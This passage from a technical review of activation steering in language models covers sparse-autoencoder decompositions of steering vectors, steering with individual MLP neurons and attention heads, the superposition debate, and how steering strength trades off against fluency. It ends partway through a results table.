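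The vector also worked on real film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, but less cleanly. Positive outputs rose from 20.2% to 37.8%, while disordered outputs rose from 16.7% to 28.7%.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the SAE only to prepare the data. They find the features that best separate positive from negative examples, multiply those features' values by a factor m between 10 and 100, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. They then compute an ordinary probe or difference in means from the altered activations.

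Zhao and colleagues call this denoising, but it doesn't remove anything. If v is the original difference in means, the new one is

v + (m − 1) Σ (z̄ᵢ₊ − z̄ᵢ₋)dᵢ

where the sum covers only the chosen features, and z̄ᵢ₊ and z̄ᵢ₋ are their average values in the two classes. The method therefore amplifies the chosen features until they outweigh everything else in the vector.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the original difference in means increased the share of outputs with the target property by 38 percentage points for Amazon reviews, and the new one by 44. For political speech, the increase went from 20 to 36 points. Neither had much effect on Twitter sentiment, with changes of −2 and 2 points. Across six concepts and both kinds of vector, the improvements ranged from 2 to 16 points. Each test used 50 prompts, so 2 points is a single output. Some of the smaller gains could also come from picking the best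 of the many combinations of m and the number of features that were tried.

In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) adapt the steering to each answer. They train SAEs on attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. The model first writes an unsteered answer. The method then moves that answer's feature values in small steps toward the average for the target class and away from the averages for the other classes. Moving the values straight to the target average made the outputs less diverse. They used the method to change how cognitively demanding a model's feedback to students was, an attribute between style and content. Optimising every answer makes the method slower than adding a fixed vector.

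### Can an SAE explain a steering vector?

An SAE might also show which concepts a steering vector represents. A researcher could feed a sentiment vector into the encoder and look at the active features to check whether the vector represents, say, restaurant food as well as cheerfulness.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that passing a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder's encoder gives misleading answers. They computed a difference-in-means steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The encoder's most active feature for this vector was number 4888, with a value of 95.0. The same feature had a value of 89.1 for a vector of zeros, and most of the other top features matched too.

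This happens because an SAE is trained on ordinary activations, not on differences between them. Ordinary activations are strongly negative along feature 4888 regardless of the text, so the SAE learned a bias of about 86 to offset this. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared negative component, so the bias alone makes the feature look active. Making the vector longer does not help, because the shared component is still missing.

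The encoder also cannot output negative values. If a feature averages 2 on positive examples and 7 on negative ones, its coefficient in the steering vector should be −5, but the SAE gives 0. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. A missing negative value can also make the SAE wrongly show another feature as active. One feature with a missing negative value had a cosine of −0.82 with a second feature that was rarely active on either kind of prompt. Moving by −5 along a unit-length first direction means moving by +4.1 along the second, and the SAE did show the second feature as active in the steering vector.

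This objection applies to using the encoder to interpret a steering vector or to rebuild one from its features. It does not affect steering with a single decoder direction, because that method never passes a steering vector through the encoder.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the texts first and subtracting afterwards. Every input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative. Because the decoder only adds, the result accounts for the whole vector except for one term:

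v = Σ (z̄ᵢ₊ − z̄ᵢ₋)dᵢ + (ē₊ − ē₋)

where ē₊ and ē₋ are the average reconstruction errors for the two classes. If the SAE reconstructs both classes equally badly in the same way, these cancel.

SAE-SSV starts from the same kind of difference, and its results suggest that the negative values matter. Seven of the ten largest weights in its sentiment vector for Llama were negative. The two largest belonged to features for negative remarks about film characters and for criticism of quality, so the vector made the model more positive largely by reducing its criticism. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also subtracts average feature values, but keeps only the features that increase the most, which solves the first problem but not the second.

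Another approach skips the encoder, so the encoder's bias cannot distort the result. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, uses gradient descent to find a small set of decoder directions that add up to a given vector. However, Mayne and colleagues warn that when some features point in nearly opposite directions, several combinations may fit the same vector.

An SAE can also allow negative values from the start. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the k values with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both positive and negative sentiment. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, contrary to earlier results, this version reconstructed activations less accurately than the usual one in both models it tested.

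In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on differences between activations, so that such differences fall within its training distribution. They match each token's activation in one set of texts with the most similar activation in the other set, subtract, and train a small SAE with 16 features on the results. They also leave out the decoder bias, so each reconstructed difference is purely a sum of feature directions.

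One test used the difference between answers to medical research questions and answers to general instructions. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the sparse autoencoder split this difference into directions for cell-signalling terms, treatment jargon, discussion of disease, and framing a topic in terms of research findings. The last is closer to a style than a subject, and the plain difference in means had mixed it with the other three.

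To measure how specific each direction was, they steered answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the concept that steering had added to each answer, and compared the names by cosine similarity. The average similarity for the directions they kept was between 0.33 and 0.46 in the four combinations of model and layer, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference in means. Part of this improvement came from discarding unclear or overlapping directions, since filtering randomly chosen differences in the same way also helped.

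## Steering with the model's own neurons

Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder to get its dictionary of directions, but every MLP block in a language model already contains a kind of dictionary, because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed output vector to the residual stream. Researchers can steer with these vectors without training anything, but they first have to find the right neurons. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 442,368 MLP neurons.

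### How a gated neuron works

A neuron in GPT-2 takes one weighted sum of the activation. In many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, a neuron takes two, using a gate vector g and an input vector u, and multiplies the results:

n = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the rescaled activation that enters the MLP, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). This function is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. The neuron then adds nw to the residual stream, where w is its output vector.

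| g·x | u·x | n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When g·x is 3, the gate is open and the neuron's effect is 20 times larger than when g·x is −3. The sign of u·x determines whether an open neuron pushes along w or in the opposite direction, so one neuron can have two different functions.

In the steering equation h' = h + αv, a person chooses α and usually keeps it fixed. A neuron also adds a vector, w, to h, but scales it by a strength n that depends on the context. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

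One way to steer with a neuron is to add αw at every token, as with any steering vector. Another is to multiply the neuron's value n by a factor m, which adds (m − 1)nw. With m = 3, this adds 11.4w at a token where n is 5.7, but only 0.56w where n is 0.28. Multiplying keeps the neuron's sensitivity to context, so it suits strengthening or suppressing a style that the text already has, but it does little to introduce a style where n is near zero.

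### A steering vector as a sum of output vectors

The output of an MLP in these models is the sum of nᵢwᵢ over all its neurons. The difference in mean MLP outputs between two sets of texts is therefore

v = Σ (n̄ᵢ₊ − n̄ᵢ₋)wᵢ

where n̄ᵢ₊ and n̄ᵢ₋ are neuron i's average values on the two sets. Unlike the similar formula for sparse autoencoders, this one has no reconstruction error.

Suppose a layer had three neurons, with average values of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on cheerful texts and 0.5, 1.1 and 2.5 on gloomy ones. Then

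v = 3.5w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 2.0w₃

If the output vectors have similar lengths, dropping w₂ barely changes v. This leaves a sparse combination of two output vectors, which a researcher could check separately. For example, the first might promote praise and the third complaints.

Because a real layer has thousands of neurons, many small terms can add up to something important. A difference in the residual stream also includes attention outputs and token embeddings, although the embeddings cancel if every text ends with the same token.

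The size of a term does not show how much it matters, because later layers may ignore it. A better guide is the estimated effect on the output:

effectᵢ ≈ (n̄ᵢ₊ − n̄ᵢ₋) × ∂m/∂nᵢ

Here m is a measure of the desired behaviour, such as the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "terrible". The derivative estimates how much m changes when neuron i's value rises slightly. A researcher can compute it for every neuron at once, then keep the neurons with the largest effects.

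If the vector came from somewhere else, such as a probe, one can look for coefficients c that minimise

‖v − Σ cᵢwᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

The penalty favours combinations with few neurons. But each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 output vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, so many combinations can fit the same vector. The combination with the smallest penalty may include neurons that are never active in cheerful text.

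*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small model in which the output of each MLP layer is exactly a sparse sum over neurons. Each of the model's five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight with the highest values stay active at each token, a limit that ordinary models don't have. In one example, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Forcing a neuron associated with hunger to a strongly negative value sharply reduced the probability of "eat" and raised the probabilities of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "point".

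### The sentiment neuron and style-specific neurons

The best-known case of steering with a single neuron predates the large transformers. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, without sentiment labels, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one character at a time and carried a list of 4,096 numbers from each step to the next.

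When they later trained a sparse linear classifier on these numbers, it relied mostly on one of them. A threshold on that number alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096. They then fixed the number at every step while the network wrote, which produced favourable reviews at 1 and complaints at −1.

Their experiment tested both detection and control, and later work often finds one without the other. Donnelly and Roegiest reported in 2019 that removing the sentiment unit hardly reduced a classifier's accuracy, so other units must have carried much of the same information. The setting also favoured a single strong unit, since product reviews mostly express approval or disapproval. A recurrent network passes its numbers directly from each step to the next, so fixing one of them affects every later step more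 directly than changing one MLP neuron in a transformer does.

In 2024, Lai, Hangya and Fraser used neurons to rewrite text in another style. Language models often copy much of the input unchanged when asked to do this. To reduce the copying, the researchers identified the neurons associated with the source style and with the target style, and excluded those associated with both. They then switched off the neurons specific to the source style while the model wrote. To make a casual message formal, they suppressed the neurons for casual style instead of adding a vector for formality.

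Switching off these neurons made words in the target style more likely, but the text became less fluent. To compensate, the researchers changed how the model chose each word, based on how word probabilities shifted between layers. They tested the full method on formality, politeness, toxicity, political slant, authorship and sentiment. Since the method combines two changes, its results do not measure how well the neurons alone control style.

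### A few hundred neurons for grammar

By 2024, most researchers who wanted interpretable units had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether the switch was necessary. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour.

The researchers studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested the selection on 40 new pairs.

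To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. Write m for the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with no neurons working) / (m for the full model − m with no neurons working)

A circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 if it alone scores "are" 3.8 points above "is", when the gap is 4 points in the full model and 0 with every neuron fixed. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only the neurons in the circuit. If those neurons account for the behaviour, the preference for "are" should disappear.

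About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and the researchers estimate that roughly 100 are needed to control the behaviour. They counted the same neuron at two different tokens twice. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders partly because they treated each entry of the MLP's output as a neuron, even though each entry mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the values nᵢ instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. It multiplies the change in a neuron's value by a derivative, as above, but treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when computing the derivative.

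These tests switch neurons off, so they show which neurons carry grammatical number but not whether those neurons can be used for steering. In a second experiment, the researchers steered an instruction-following version of the model as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a strong effect on the answer, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's values by a factor between −4 and 4.

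Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

Both experiments measure the next word. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and chose a separate factor for each group. Agreement and state capitals also have one correct answer, while a cheerful or formal style affects word choice throughout a passage. Style may therefore involve more neurons, or different ones at different points in the text.

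### Choosing neurons that work together

Adding the separately measured effects of several neurons can give the wrong total. Suppose a later layer multiplies two numbers, a and b. Raising them by δ₁ and δ₂ changes the product by

(a + δ₁)(b + δ₂) − ab = bδ₁ + aδ₂ + δ₁δ₂

The last term appears only when both change, so testing each neuron alone misses it. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for such interactions.

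Their neurons are the individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons. But a matrix turns each head's output into its contribution to the residual stream, so each of these numbers also multiplies a fixed vector. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts where it performs a task and prompts where it does not, and take the difference in each neuron's average value.
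2. Estimate the effect of adding that difference to each neuron, and select the neurons with the largest estimated effects.
3. With these changes in place, estimate the effects again, adjust each neuron's strength and replace neurons that no longer help. Repeat this for up to 50 steps.

The researchers tested 12 tasks, such as translating a word into French, converting a verb to the past tense and picking the fruit from a list. The prompts demonstrating a task contained ten solved examples, and the test prompts contained none. In the table, a task is extractive if its answer is a word in the prompt and abstractive otherwise. A function vector is a steering vector made from the average outputs of selected attention heads.

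| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | Qwen 3 8B, abstractive | Qwen 3 8B, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% |
| 64 neurons, one shared strength | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| 64 neurons after refinement | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% |

The 64 neurons are less than 0.1% of those in the attention heads, and 4 to 32 were enough for many tasks. With fewer than 64, spreading them across layers worked much better than choosing them all from one layer. The step-by-step refinement made a large difference, which supports the argument about interactions.

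The comparison with function vectors is less informative because Ernst and colleagues optimised their neurons for the correct answers to each task, whereas a function vector is an average computed without such optimisation. A vector trained on the same answers would be a fairer comparison. The accuracy figures also cover only the first token of each answer.

A test on AxBench is closer to steering style, because the model has to write whole answers that express a given concept. The method performed about as well as standard steering vectors with 64 neurons and matched recent trained methods with 1,024.

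Ernst and colleagues then examined 150 concepts in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, each of which they could steer well with a set of 256 neurons. Related concepts tended to have overlapping sets, and concepts involving informal speech formed one cluster. However, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, although the concepts ranged from grammar to personal struggles. Perhaps these neurons help to express almost any concept. If so, roughly a third of the neurons in a typical set would not be specific to its concept, and a researcher looking for neurons specific to informality would first have to exclude the shared ones.

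### Steering with one output vector

The *Neuron Persona Library* is an online collection of results from steering Qwen3-8B with each of its MLP neurons separately. Its makers added each neuron's output vector at that neuron's own layer, once in each direction, and asked the model "Who are you?" If the reply was incoherent, they tried again with weaker steering.

The unsteered model replies that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. When steered, it identified itself as a person or thing other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%). One neuron in layer 7 made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." Another 4.0% were off topic. A single neuron's output vector can therefore change a reply completely, but a randomly chosen one rarely produces a new persona. The replies all come from one prompt, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, classified them without human checks.

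Choosing neurons for a purpose works much better. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open-weight models based on the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, an automatic description of those passages, and the words that the neuron's output vector promotes. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the selection, without labelled examples. The output vectors of the chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods.

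The same neurons were less competitive as detectors of harmful text, generally beating keyword search but usually losing to classifiers trained on labelled examples. This contrast resembles the one between linear probes and the difference in means. A neuron's output vector may steer well because the model already adds this direction during normal use, so later layers are likely to respond to it.

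Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions. This gives one matrix per layer, which translates an activation or an output vector into words. Because the J-lens is an average, it may miss what a neuron does in an unusual context.

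### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The main objection to steering with neurons is that many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a formality neuron also responded to French geography, turning it up to make text more formal could also add references to French places. The usual explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition.

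The evidence that individual neurons in language models are hard to interpret once looked strong. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, OpenAI researchers found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Researchers could also describe the same neuron differently when they looked at different texts.

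Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that such studies focused on what activates a neuron and neglected what the neuron adds. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model toward "John" both in a prompt about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its value is negative, so it pushes opposite to its output vector, w, and a researcher who steered with +w would steer in the wrong direction.

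In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. These results are encouraging for steering, which uses only the output side of a neuron. But a neuron that adds one concept at a time could add different concepts in different contexts, particularly if it pushes along w in some and against w in others.

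In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

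Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts got that way by extending to nearby concepts during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think them unrelated.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study from the same company, tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in the selected experts to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depended mostly on a few strongly active neurons.

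AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong values from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching that neuron off. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and their case is strongest for strong values, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range.

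The share of inactive neurons depends heavily on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the Goodfire study. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, but the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A short list of neurons may therefore leave out much of what a large model does at a given token, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

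Korznikov and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for the older view. They trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one in their small model and found that each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Cammarata's experiments with image models suggest that limited space has a different effect. When Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind of car.

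These results are compatible if the type of training matters. An MLP trained to imitate 8,192 specialised neurons may need to mix them, while a small network trained without neurons to imitate can learn coarser concepts instead. The second case is closer to how companies train language models, but the evidence for it here comes from images.

Differences in method also explain part of the disagreement. The Sparse Transformer study used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and included weaker activations in the test. Descriptions of neurons in a comparable ordinary model gave only 60.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Goodfire used research agents that could run experiments, concentrated on strong activations, and studied a much larger model with gated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates and mixtures of experts may have made neurons more specialised. If so, the poor results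 from 2023 could be accurate for the models of that time.

The older view explains why a neuron's most activating texts can look unrelated and why descriptions based on them often fail. The newer view explains why a neuron can add the same word in unrelated contexts and why a few hundred neurons can account for subject–verb agreement. To combine the two, Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that models compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because overlap in both places would create too much interference and partly because the stream has much less room.

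Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, whose output vectors all lie in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, adding the output vector of a formality neuron would also move the activation slightly along the output vectors of many other neurons. Scaling the neuron's value has the same side effect, but only at tokens where the neuron is active.

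## Strength, fluency and side effects

Users of a steering direction have to choose how strongly to apply it, whether it comes from contrasting texts, an adapter, a sparse autoencoder or a neuron. At low strengths the text barely changes. As strength rises, the text takes on the intended style or sentiment, then stops following the prompt, and eventually repeats a few words. In the steered summaries of news articles, quality was already falling by a strength of 1.

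### Why a few words take over

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive this pattern from a simplified language model that turns each context into one vector and converts that vector linearly into word scores. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, steering with the difference in means changes the probability p of each next word as follows:

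new probability ∝ p × e^(αM)

M is a word's average log-probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average in contexts without the concept. Suppose only three words can come next, and M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "table".

| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
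| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

As α increases, a word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the words' current probabilities. That average rises with α, so "happy" gains probability until α is about 2.25 and then loses it to "ecstatic". At a strength of 2 or 3 the model picks among several cheerful words, but at 5 it nearly always picks the same one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every word's probability rises and then falls in this way, except for words with the highest or lowest M. They observed the same pattern in real language models.

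For small steering strengths α, the theory predicts that the model's loss on ordinary text grows with α², so doubling the strength quadruples the increase in loss. Measurements on a million tokens of web text showed the predicted U-shaped curve around zero in every model tested. The proof that steering always worsens prediction assumes that the unsteered model already predicts as well as it can, which is only roughly true of real models.

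At very large strengths, h + αv points almost exactly along v, regardless of h. The model rescales this vector before computing word scores, so the output stops depending on the prompt. With a joy vector at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". With a depression vector, they included "sadness" and "despair".

To choose a strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the point where the text clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality above a set limit. The chosen strength depends on how one measures quality. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward six personas, including a humorous and a passionate one. For five of the six, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the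 writing had become incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track the loss of coherence either, and scores on an instruction-following test declined only after coherence had collapsed. An LLM judge that read the text detected the incoherence earlier. Amplifying a persona damaged the text at lower strengths than suppressing one did.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation. In the earlier example, adding 5v to (1, 2, 0, −1) reduced its angle to v from 61 to 19 degrees and increased its length from 2.4 to 6.6. The same 5v would turn an activation ten times as long by only 9 degrees. Activation lengths vary between layers and model families, so one fixed α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of each activation's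 own length:

h' = h + α‖h‖v

With v scaled to length 1, an α of 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the activation.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) asked whether models represent concepts in the angle or the length (norm) of their activations. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, two of which contained film reviews labelled for sentiment. Linear probes worked about as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the original activations, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing.

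This supports methods that rotate an activation toward v without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva write the rotation with a separate control for length:

h' = β‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v, γ is the desired cosine with v, and β scales the length. Setting β = 1 keeps the length unchanged.

Keeping the length unchanged was harmful for large rotations. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on Wikipedia passages by a factor of about 1.8. The steering effect varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Ordinary addition, with α chosen at each token to reach the same γ, also did less damage than rotation at a fixed length.

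Rotation and addition affect the rest of the activation differently. If h starts perpendicular to v, rotating it to γ = 0.7 at a fixed length shrinks its original content to 71% of its size. Adding enough of v to reach the same γ leaves that content intact but makes the activation 1.4 times as long. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for other information the model needs.

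That explanation seems incomplete, because β enlarges the concept and everything else in the activation by the same factor. The next block rescales its input, so it receives the same vector for any β. Length matters only when the block adds its output back to the residual stream, because an output of a given size changes the direction of a longer activation less. Perhaps the extra length limits how far later layers, disturbed by the steering, can shift the activation in the wrong direction.

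Aparin and Gaintseva recommend setting angle and length separately instead of controlling both with a single α. They give no rule for choosing β and steered only one layer per model. Restoring the original length after adding a fixed αv made little difference, so controlling length alone does not prevent damage.

### The window between control and collapse

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, uses the same geometry to ask when a single MLP neuron can control a model. A neuron's output vector is usually almost perpendicular to the activation. If the push along it is g times as long as the activation, the cosine between the result and the output vector is therefore

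cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The behaviour changes at one value of this cosine, called the trigger, and the text becomes incoherent at another, called the ceiling. Steering can change the behaviour and keep the text coherent only if the trigger is below the ceiling. The range between them is the control window.

Pushing activations along neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched the model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. The switch takes a push 0.31 times as long as the activation, which gives the pushed activation a cosine of about 0.3 with the direction of the push. Pushes along randomly chosen neurons in the same model collapsed the text at an average of 1.37 times the activation's length, a cosine of about 0.81, which leaves a wide range of usable strengths.

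Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition of coherent control. It is useful because researchers can estimate the ceiling before steering, from the lengths of the output vector and a typical activation, though they still have to find the trigger by experiment. Text collapsed at a similar multiple in five Qwen and Llama models, 1.37 to 1.65, but at only 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. A push large enough to switch languages in Qwen would already be at the point of collapse in Gemma.

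Choosing neurons by derivatives can miss important ones, such as the language neuron. It ranked in the bottom few percent by that measure because a small change in its value hardly affects the next word, although a large change switches the language. Formality and cheerfulness come in degrees, so their thresholds are probably less sharp. Liu treats length as irrelevant after normalisation, but Aparin and Gaintseva found that it affects stability.

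### Strength that depends on context

The method that Hsu and colleagues used to steer two fields of one output in opposite directions is called contextual linear activation steering (CLAS). It replaces the fixed strength with one calculated from the activation:

h' = h + (c·h + b)v

Training adjusts the vector c and the constant b at each layer so that the model predicts examples of the desired output, while v and the model's weights stay fixed. In the experiments, ten examples were enough for this training, and finding v required up to 200 additional labelled prompts. The table shows success rates averaged over four models.

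| Task | Fixed strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Overly ornate vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 42.0% | 76.0% |

CLAS shows no clear benefit over the fixed method for sentiment and ornate vocabulary, where the differences are smaller than the variation between models. Its gains on the harder tasks are large, but they may not all come from adapting to context, because CLAS could also learn a different strength for each layer, while the fixed method used the same strength at every layer.

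CLAS sometimes worked even with a random direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, random directions succeeded 72.4% of the time with CLAS and 32.0% with a fixed strength, averaged over all 11 tasks. Much of the success must therefore come from the trained strength, as in a rank-1 adapter. Random directions were competitive with proper steering vectors on six tasks, but not on sentiment or ornate vocabulary.

CLAS is also much faster to tune. For the same Qwen model, training took 168 seconds on average, while searching for a fixed strength by generating and grading text at each candidate value took about an hour. For simple changes of style, this speed may be a better reason to use CLAS than the quality of its results.

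### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues attribute much of the loss of coherence to irrelevant content that a difference in means picks up from the residual stream.

To find where a persona arises, the researchers tracked how the difference in means changed from block to block. Its direction changed sharply at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution and the layer's total difference. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six personas, and they named these Style Modulation Heads. When they set the outputs of Qwen's high-scoring heads to zero, the personas faded but coherence and MMLU scores held steady.

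Steering only these heads gave a better trade-off between persona strength and coherence. One comparison measured the highest average persona score, out of 100, that each method reached while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, while steering the residual stream after the MLP block reached 17.8. The heads were the best of five places to steer in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. In Llama, the exceptions came from amplifying undesirable personas, such as sycophancy.

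A fixed matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so adding a constant vector to the three heads is the same as adding one constant vector to the stream after that attention block. The method is therefore ordinary steering with a different direction. The usual difference in means, added to the stream after attention, scored 29.6 for humour, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the cleaner direction.

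The heads may be harder to find in larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Izawa and colleagues found them in several layers instead of one.

### Keeping attention on the prompt

Steering can also make a model overlook its prompt. An attention head gives more weight to tokens whose key vectors match the current token's query vector. Some methods steer by adding a vector r to the queries. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show that this changes the score of token j by

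λ(r·kⱼ) / √d

where λ is the strength, kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in it. If every score rose by the same amount, the attention weights would not change. The vector therefore moves attention only through differences between keys.

In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering shifted attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and stronger steering shifted more of it. In one maths problem, a steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt.

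Preventing every shift in attention would remove most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues instead developed Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), which blocks only the harmful shifts. They collect the differences between the keys of high-attention and low-attention tokens on ordinary tasks and find the main directions of these differences. They then subtract the components of r along those directions, but only in the 20% of heads most at risk.

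The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. General ability is the average score on tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Truthfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Steering the queries | 66.1 | 26.6 |
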